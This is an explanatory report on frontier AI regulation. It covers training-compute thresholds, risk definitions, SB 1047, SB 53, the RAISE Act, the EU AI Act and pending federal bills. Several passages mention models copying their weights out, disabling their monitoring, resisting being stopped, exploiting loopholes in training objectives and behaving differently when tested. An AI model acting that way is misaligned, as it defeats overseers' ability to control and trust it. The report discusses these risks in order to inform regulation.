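# Regulatory standards for frontier AI development: training requirements, risk assessments and release decisions

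## What the rules govern and which are in force

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and voluntary agreements that govern how companies build and release frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A developer is one of the few companies that train these models, not one of the many that build products on them or use them. The rules for developers mainly address large-scale risks, such as a model contributing to mass casualties, very large economic damage or a loss of human control over AI.

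The first serious attempts to regulate frontier AI date from 2023, when the UK hosted an AI safety summit and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom signed a much lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois then passed very similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine such frameworks up to June 2026 and finds that all of them require developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. The nine differ on which models and which harms these duties cover.

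### From data to release

Developers begin by collecting training data, including web pages, books, computer code and, increasingly, text written by other models. Rules can control what goes into this data. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. A rule aimed at large-scale risk might instead require them to exclude material such as detailed laboratory protocols for handling dangerous viruses.

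The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and in pretraining it learns to predict the next piece of text across all that data. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, so it is the easiest stage to measure from outside. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, and it determines whom many laws cover. Developers budget compute in advance, so a legal duty can begin before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. For example, SB 53 defines a frontier developer to include anyone who has started training a model and intends to use the required amount of compute, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

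Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Much of a model's behavior comes from this stage. Rules can restrict what developers reward or require them to keep records of it. They can also count the compute used, as SB 53 does by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a model's total training compute.

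Testing happens throughout this process and continues afterwards. Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model can carry out a specified harmful task or help someone else do so. A rule-maker can prescribe the tests, name who runs them, or set in advance which results require stronger protections.

A developer's own staff usually use a model before anyone else does, to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. A rule that starts at release doesn't cover this period, although a model could copy itself or sabotage its monitoring during internal use just as well as after release. SB 53 regulates internal use lightly, by requiring large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

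Many models then go to a restricted group of outsiders. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Whether this counts as a release depends on the wording of the law. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to let an outside party use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to fifty banks for daily work therefore triggers release duties, but sending it to an outside group for testing does not.

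A developer that releases a model to the public through an app or a programming interface keeps the weights and can withdraw the model later. If the developer instead releases the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them, so a regulator's order to stop the release is useful only if it comes beforehand.

After release, developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and let them work for longer on each task. Any of these changes can affect what a model can do. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version", but leaves each developer to explain in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.

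### Rules on process, on the model and on use

Process rules govern how a company works, such as what plans it writes, how it guards its model weights and who approves a release. SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules. It does not prohibit any model capability, so a company that writes an adequate framework, follows it and reports truthfully has complied, however dangerous its model turns out to be. This is the obvious weakness of process rules, but they can apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and the state can write them without tests of its own.

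A rule on the finished model sets a condition that the model must meet. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would require models to meet government-set safety standards. Such a rule comes closer to what the public cares about, but its value depends on the quality of the test. A laboratory test may miss an ability that the model shows a month later, once a user has found a better prompt or given it better tools.

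A rule on use governs what people do with a model and in what setting. Examples are criminal laws against hacking and the EU AI Act's requirements for AI in hiring. The argument for regulating use is that the same model helps both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, so the harm lies in how people use it, and existing authorities already know how to deal with poisoning. This argument is good for everyday harms but much weaker for large-scale risks, because punishment does not undo a pandemic, and if a model escapes its developer's control there may be no user to punish. The frontier laws therefore concentrate on the developer.

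### What counts as large-scale risk

California, New York and Illinois share one definition, almost word for word. Besides the Californian text, it appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

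- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following.

A model may provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Biological weapons cause the most concern because a pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released. The fear is that a model could provide the troubleshooting that once required a trained specialist. The definition excludes information already public in substantially similar form, so a model that repeats a textbook does not meet it.

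The model may carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, this clause does not cover a criminal gang that steers a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, even if the damage passes $1 billion. That gap is odd, given that CSIS traces the White House's increased concern about frontier models in 2026 to Mythos and its skill at finding vulnerabilities.

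A model may also evade the control of its developer or user. It might copy its weights to an outside server, disable the software that monitors it, or continue a task after its operators try to stop it. This danger is the least familiar and the hardest to assess. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) conclude in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, that the conditions that could trigger such catastrophic risks are still not understood well enough.

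The single-incident requirement makes the definition narrower than it appears from the numerical thresholds. If a model acting unsupervised defrauded 100,000 people of $20,000 each in separate schemes, the losses would total $2 billion, but arguably no incident would meet the test. Falls in share prices also do not count as damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a 2026 draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, left out the words "single incident".

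The EU's AI Act uses a broader concept, "systemic risk", with no threshold for casualties or financial damage. The term covers significant effects on the EU market from the most capable models, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where the harm can spread at scale. CSIS lists large-scale manipulation, infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm among the risks covered, and judges that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state. Qiao and colleagues also define risk broadly, with separate categories for the integrity of information and for slow effects on employment and education.

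A narrow definition makes it clearer what a company must test for, while a wide one also covers harm that accumulates without any single disaster but leaves more room for argument over what a developer must do. In practice, the definitions differ less than their wording suggests. The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary document detailing how developers can meet the Act's duties, lists four risks for them to assess every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Of these, only harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the state laws.

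### What is in force in December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's is binding so far. The EU, China and South Korea also have binding rules in force.

| Regime | Status | Effective date | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | August 1, 2024; general-purpose model duties from August 2, 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework |
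| New York RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in force | January 1, 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, not yet in force | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| China's pre-release filing | In force | August 15, 2023 | Security assessment and filing for public services able to sway opinion |
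| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | January 22, 2026 | Assess and reduce risks across the life of the largest systems |
| US federal arrangements | Operating, voluntary | Various; first accord deadline December 31, 2026 | Government testing before release; outside auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | None | Evaluations under a new regulator, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | None | Approval before release |
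| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None | Government testing against binding standards |

Secondary sources disagree about when the American laws take effect, for reasons that are clear from the statutes. SB 53 names no general start date, so under California's default rule it took effect on the January 1 after its signing. The National Law Review gives that date, January 1, 2026, and adds that some provisions start a year later. In the statute, the 2027 dates apply to reports that state agencies must write. Developers' duties are not delayed until then, and the state already runs a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

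New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, in March 2026. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that Hochul signed an amending act on March 27, 2026. That act replaced the substance of the law and moved the start date to 2027, so sources that give a 2026 date are relying on superseded text.

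Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, takes effect in stages (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, but the safety framework and the audit are not required until 2028. The clause on reports for new models has no start date, so it seems to apply from 2027, a year before developers need the framework whose results those reports are meant to summarise.

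No federal statute governs frontier AI, but there are voluntary arrangements. Five companies have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate models before release. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for such pre-release access. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump and six companies signed a nonbinding accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3 the two sides set deadlines for four of its goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards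 and board reviews.

The government can still restrict access to models under a voluntary system. In June 2026 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as a formal version of what the administration already does.

Congress is moving quickly on these bills by its own standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after its discussion draft, according to the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally signed on to the new text. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI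 Act has a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

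## Choosing between voluntary commitments, disclosure, binding standards and licences

The three bills before Congress differ mainly in how much they would require, from evaluation alone to approval before release. Choosing among these options means deciding who knows enough to judge whether a model is safe, and who should bear the consequences if that judgment is wrong.

### The options, from least to most compulsion

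Under voluntary commitments, developers make promises that no authority can enforce. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This last promise is demanding, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether its models exceed it. Relying on such promises makes sense if companies understand their models far better than governments do and have strong enough reasons to act on what they know. If companies misjudge the risks, most of the harm falls on the public.

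Mandatory disclosure leaves the safety decision with the company but requires it to publish its plans and results truthfully. SB 53 works mostly this way. Disclosure suits a government that knows less than the companies and wants to learn from them. The public is still harmed if a company makes an honest mistake, because a company that accurately reports a serious risk may go ahead anyway.

With binding standards, the government sets a condition that the company or its model must meet, and someone other than the company checks. This works only if an outsider can write a test that measures the danger. A lax test falsely reassures the public, and a badly designed one makes companies spend money on precautions that do not help.

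A licence reverses the default by barring the company from training or releasing the model until the state agrees, so uncertainty counts against approval. If the regulator wrongly refuses, the developer and everyone who would have benefited from the model lose out. Governments license aircraft and medicines this way because nobody can undo a crash or a poisoning, but those regulators have decades of test data.

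Liability requires a company to compensate victims after harm occurs, and the prospect of paying encourages it to take care beforehand. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of SB 1047 that California law already makes people liable for harm they cause through "want of ordinary care". In a letter to Governor Newsom about the bill, Anthropic (2024) argued that companies are better placed than most others to work out which precautions prevent catastrophe, so the law should reward good outcomes instead of prescribing methods. Liability is weaker against disasters such as a pandemic, which could cost far more than any company owns, because the company would pay nothing extra for damage beyond that point. Compulsory insurance would help pay the compensation, but insurers would have to price an event that has never happened.

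### The case for acting before harm

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early argument for regulating development itself. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that rules for particular settings, such as policing or power stations, would miss some of the worst risks, because criminals and hostile governments can also use general-purpose models.

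Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add compute, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, have sometimes improved suddenly. Users then find prompts and tools that get more out of the same model. Events since 2023 support this concern only in part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each warned in early 2025 that an upcoming model might cross one of their danger thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Developers therefore anticipated the kind of danger months ahead, but their tests could not establish whether a model already posed it. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic also predicted that serious misuse in cyberattacks and biology could become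 possible in as little as one to three years, and Mythos appeared 20 months later.

The next premise, which has held up well, is that deployed models are hard to make safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Bommasani and colleagues add that recent models exploit loopholes in their training objectives and can often detect when someone is testing them, so a good test result may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, accepts that training alone cannot stop determined misuse but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the market is ahead of the law because companies already add content filters, human oversight and live monitoring around the model. That is a good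 reason not to write one technique into a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving companies free to skip these measures.

The last premise is that capabilities spread. In 2023, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within about a week of Meta giving researchers access. Outsiders took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model. Training at the frontier is becoming more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of individual training programmes for the current frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars, with projections of one to three billion per model by late 2027. Yet the compute needed to reach any given level of performance keeps falling, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model. Many companies can therefore eventually match the few that can afford to lead, so a rule on the leaders mostly gives society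 time to prepare defences.

These premises do not show how likely a catastrophe is, or that a regulator would prevent one. Anderljung and colleagues were cautious about the remedy. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, a duty to register and report so that regulators can see what companies are building, and a way to enforce the standards. Their options for enforcement included a supervisory authority with the power to penalise companies, and a licence for deployment and potentially for development.

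### The case against, and the replies

Many critics say the evidence is too weak. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made this objection to SB 1047. *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024), from the California Chamber of Commerce's newsletter CalChamber Alert, quotes her complaint that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. She also noted that it relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist. Bommasani and colleagues reply that evidence includes more than past harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would kill people. Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, so the public record is thin partly because no law made them share it. This reply is a convincing case for disclosure but a weaker one for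 licences, because a regulator with poor evidence will also make poor decisions about which models to allow.

Rules can also become outdated. SB 1047 identified dangerous models by their training compute, but within months of its veto, much of the progress was coming from models that use more compute while they answer, which a training threshold does not count. In a 2024 letter, Anthropic proposed adaptable regulation, such as requiring a company to have a safety process without dictating its contents. It suggested that more prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense once best practices had settled, perhaps in as little as two to three years. The two-year mark was August 2026. But flexible rules leave the company to decide what counts as good enough.

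The fear of capture is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves and shut out competitors who cannot afford to comply. The suspicion is fair, since *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors who worked for such companies. But Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, according to ThePrint, and OpenAI opposed the bill outright. A high threshold can also exempt small companies altogether. Neither point fully removes the worry, since OpenAI asked for federal rules instead, and large companies can lobby in Washington too. However, a purely voluntary system offers little protection against capture, because the companies write all the rules themselves.

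OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that SB 1047 would slow progress and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Lofgren was more concerned about the effect on open-weight models, which have contributed a great deal to research. A ban on risky releases weighs most heavily on the developers of these models, because they cannot withdraw a model if they turn out to be wrong about its risks. The best reply is that such a ban affects only models dangerous enough to trigger it, but a slow regulator could also hold up harmless models. The risk of delay is a much stronger argument against licences than against disclosure.

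Kwon also argued that only a clear federal framework would preserve America's lead over China. Yet Chinese companies also face mandatory security assessments, although these largely concern public opinion. Some safety duties help a country stay ahead. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before its release, and a duty to protect the weights makes this harder. A long pause in one country alone would still give rivals time to catch up.

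### What compliance would cost

The most detailed estimate for frontier models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It puts compliance at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society, a nonprofit, priced the European Parliament's draft duties for such models, which were the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need:

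- five extra staff for at least three months, on San Francisco salaries, to run internal evaluations
- an outside evaluation, at a price based on interviews with experts and on audits in other regulated industries
- about €360,000 of documentation and quality management

For a model trained with 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), the total is roughly €820,000. For one trained with a hundred times as much compute, it is about €1.4 million, out of an investment of €2 billion. The percentages understate the burden because the investment includes the full price of chips that a company will reuse for later models. The figures also leave out any delay to the release. The Future Society used them to argue for stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer low numbers. Even so, they lend some support to the worry about small competitors, because the burden as a share of investment is about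 nineteen times heavier for the smallest model than for the largest.

Critics of regulation have produced higher estimates, but even these are small relative to what the biggest companies spend on training. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined a proposed federal rule requiring quarterly reports on advanced models. The Commerce Department expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Industry groups called this far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The same method gave 1,070 to 2,810 hours for an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Asking chatbots is a weak method, as the spread of answers suggests, and the American Enterprise Institute, which published both sets of estimates,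 is a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation. But even the highest estimate, at $200 an hour, would come to about $560,000, or 0.6% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

Other estimates put compliance at a much larger share of costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. These estimates cover AI systems in general, many of which are cheap to build. For a frontier training run costing $400 million, €400,000 would add about 0.1%.

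Delayed releases probably cost developers more than paperwork does. A developer that has to hold back a finished model for three months loses revenue and perhaps its lead, and none of these estimates includes that loss. Only one study, by the economic consultancy Encina Advisors (2024), tried to predict wider effects. According to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), it concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state if SB 1047 passed. The California Chamber of Commerce, which publicised the study, led the coalition against the bill. Because the bill never became law, nobody can check the prediction.

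### SB 1047

SB 1047 followed a milder federal measure. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training models above a threshold of 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests found. Companies had to disclose this information only to officials, and the order gave nobody the power to block a model. The quarterly reports that Rinehart examined were part of a proposed Commerce Department rule to implement the order. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. Because a president can revoke an executive order and the Seoul commitments had no legal force, people who wanted lasting duties turned to legislatures.

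State Senator Scott Wiener's bill went much further. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol that described when it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy or derivative under the developer's control, but not recalling copies that other people had downloaded.

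Further duties applied before a developer used the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, so they would have covered most internal use as well as release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Critical harm included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model. This was a binding standard rather than a licence because no official had to approve anything in advance. The developer judged the risk itself, an outside auditor checked its compliance every year, and the state could sue it.

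The bill also put duties on computing providers running a cluster that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, enough in theory to reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the provider had to record who the customer was and how they paid, and assess whether they intended to train one. The provider also had to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

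Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The attorney general could ask a court for an order before any harm occurred. In a lawsuit, the quality of a company's safety protocol would count as evidence of whether the company had taken reasonable care, so companies had a financial reason to write a good one.

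SB 1047 split both the AI industry and the Democratic Party. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety as supporters. Anthropic first asked for changes. After legislators had made many of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that companies like itself could manage the burden. It still worried that the attorney general could overreach by going to court before any harm had occurred. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the same amendments but saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". OpenAI also opposed the bill. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Senator Wiener replied that the company's letter did not criticise "a single provision".

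Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

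These reasons do not fit together well. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover more companies, which would do little to protect innovation. Judging a model by the setting in which it is used, as Newsom preferred, also does little about a model that helps someone make a pathogen at home. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is the clearest evidence of what mattered. It also singles out models by training compute and reserves its heavier duties for the largest companies, and it differs from the bill he vetoed mainly in how much it requires companies to do.

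### The evidence dilemma and the turn to disclosure

When vetoing the bill, Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what California should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 as the result of that study, starts from what the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI calls the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

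Bommasani and colleagues answer that policy should itself produce evidence. They recommend that companies publish information about their safety practices and tests, that the law protect outside researchers who examine models and employees who report dangers, and that governments collect reports of harm after release. They point out that tobacco companies suppressed research on their products and oil companies misrepresented what they knew about climate risk, so policymakers made decisions without facts that those industries already had. They do not accuse AI companies of similar conduct, but they conclude that governments should verify companies' claims while drawing on their expertise. They also advise judging models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

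This is a sensible way to resolve the dilemma if warnings arrive well before disasters and someone has the power to act on them. With disclosure alone, a state could learn from a truthful report that a model was dangerous and still have no legal means of stopping its release.

California's legislature followed the softer part of this advice. In July 2025, SB 53 still required annual third-party audits, but the California State Assembly noted in an analysis that, unlike SB 1047, it did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Legislators then dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's pre-training safety procedures, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties based on computing cost, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

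New York took a similar path. The RAISE Act originally prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. DLA Piper (2025) reported that a planned amendment would remove this prohibition, and the final version was closer to California's law. It remained stricter in some areas, such as incident reporting, where companies have 72 hours rather than California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois then added the yearly independent audit that California had dropped, though the audit checks a company's procedures and cannot block a model.

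### Why compulsion returned to the agenda in 2026

Mythos weakened the claim that large-scale cyber risk was hypothetical. It also led a White House opposed to regulation to turn to export controls and a nonbinding accord. Supporters of mandatory rules can now argue that if a government will intervene anyway when alarmed, companies may be better off with a statute that sets out in advance what could trigger an order and how to appeal. Opponents can reply that the episode shows existing powers are enough, although export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners and are a poor fit for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

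Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a published plan to a licence, so the poll gives little indication of which option people want. The same article describes the AI industry as increasingly willing to accept regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

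Whether Congress will act is less clear. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. November's midterm elections shifted the balance somewhat. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes an appetite in the new Congress for what it calls heavy-handed regulation, but predicts that any bill will face a president who prefers a light touch. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so unless Trump changes his position, binding standards or a licence would need far more Republican support than any current bill has.

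## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Any law on frontier AI has to pick out the few models that could cause large-scale harm, but nobody can measure that danger before a model exists. Legislators therefore rely on proxies: the computing power or money that went into a model, the size of the company behind it, its test results, or a regulator's decision to designate it. A developer has to wait longer for the proxies that are closely related to danger than for those that are only loosely related to it.

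### Calculating training compute

Most frontier laws start with training compute. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and developers know from their budgets whether they will cross the line. For language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

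Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10^25 operations (6 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13). That is nearly ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but 4% short of the 10^26 threshold in American laws. If post-training adds another 10%, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which exceeds the American threshold too. Coverage can therefore depend on whether a law counts post-training. SB 53 does, and so does the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

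Developers use existing models to write some of the text that they train new models on, and this can take a lot of computing before training starts. The European Commission counts this computing, but neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act mentions it, so a developer could leave it out to stay under the American threshold. A developer could also stay under the threshold by stopping training slightly early, or by training several specialised models separately and combining them.

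By the same formula, a strong model can fall well below these lines. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on an earlier model, V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's line and a thirtieth of the American one. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the EU's line.

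Someone who does not know these numbers can estimate compute from the chips instead. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would together reach 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29 days. If each chip rents for $2 per hour, the shorter run costs about $14 million and the longer one about $140 million.

These costs explain why people argue over a factor of ten. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a 10^25 threshold in a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That seems exaggerated, because most startups adapt existing models and never pay for a training run of this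 size. But Sacks is right that the bill would reach more companies over time, because a fixed threshold covers smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

### Cost, revenue and research spending

Adding a cost threshold can exempt developers who reach a compute threshold cheaply, as SB 1047's $100 million test would have done for those who reached 10^26 operations. Like compute, cost is mostly known from the budget before training starts. But it depends on the price of chips, and a developer that owns its chips or rents them from a related company has some freedom to report a low figure.

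Legislators can also set spending thresholds that cover models that are cheap to train. Michigan's H.B. 4668, a bill still at an early stage, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models in the previous 12 months. CSIS suggests that these thresholds were meant to cover DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million. The $100 million threshold matters because a developer can run hundreds of expensive experiments before a cheap final training run.

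A company's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. Revenue thresholds are mainly useful for exempting companies that cannot afford compliance staff. Regulators can check revenue in a company's accounts, but the figure lags behind the company's growth. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

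A company could also put its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary with little revenue. Laws count the revenue of affiliated companies together to prevent this, but the July FRONTIER Act may leave a gap because it defines affiliates as entities linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes direct ownership, so a laboratory might not have to count the revenue of a parent company that owns it directly. This looks like a drafting error, since California's definition includes both direct and indirect control.

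Research spending is a better measure than revenue for laboratories that raise billions from investors before they have customers. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it, so a company can't shrink the total by recording its chips as a long-term investment. It could still dispute which spending is for AI, especially if the same engineers and chips also serve its other products.

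### Tested capability and designation

A capability test comes closest to measuring what the law is meant to control. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to models defined by what they can do rather than by a fixed amount of compute, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill also covers systems that combine several models, which a threshold for each model would miss.

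The main problem with a capability threshold is timing. A developer has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, and therefore whether the law requires testing. Developers that would rather not be covered have a reason to test half-heartedly. The threshold also cannot trigger duties that must apply before training, such as securing the weights, unless the developer predicts the model's capabilities.

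Under the last approach, a regulator designates individual models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do this for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, based on factors such as their size, benchmark results and number of users. A developer cannot avoid designation by adjusting its training run, though it can contest the decision. But the regulator has to notice the model first, and by then the developer may have released it.

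California considered a weaker version in an earlier draft of SB 53. If the attorney general found that smaller developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal for managing it. The legislature would still have had to pass a new law to extend the duties to those developers. Legislators dropped the provision, although it would have addressed one of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

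### How the main rules draw the line

| Rule | Model threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | None |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, for the heavier duties |
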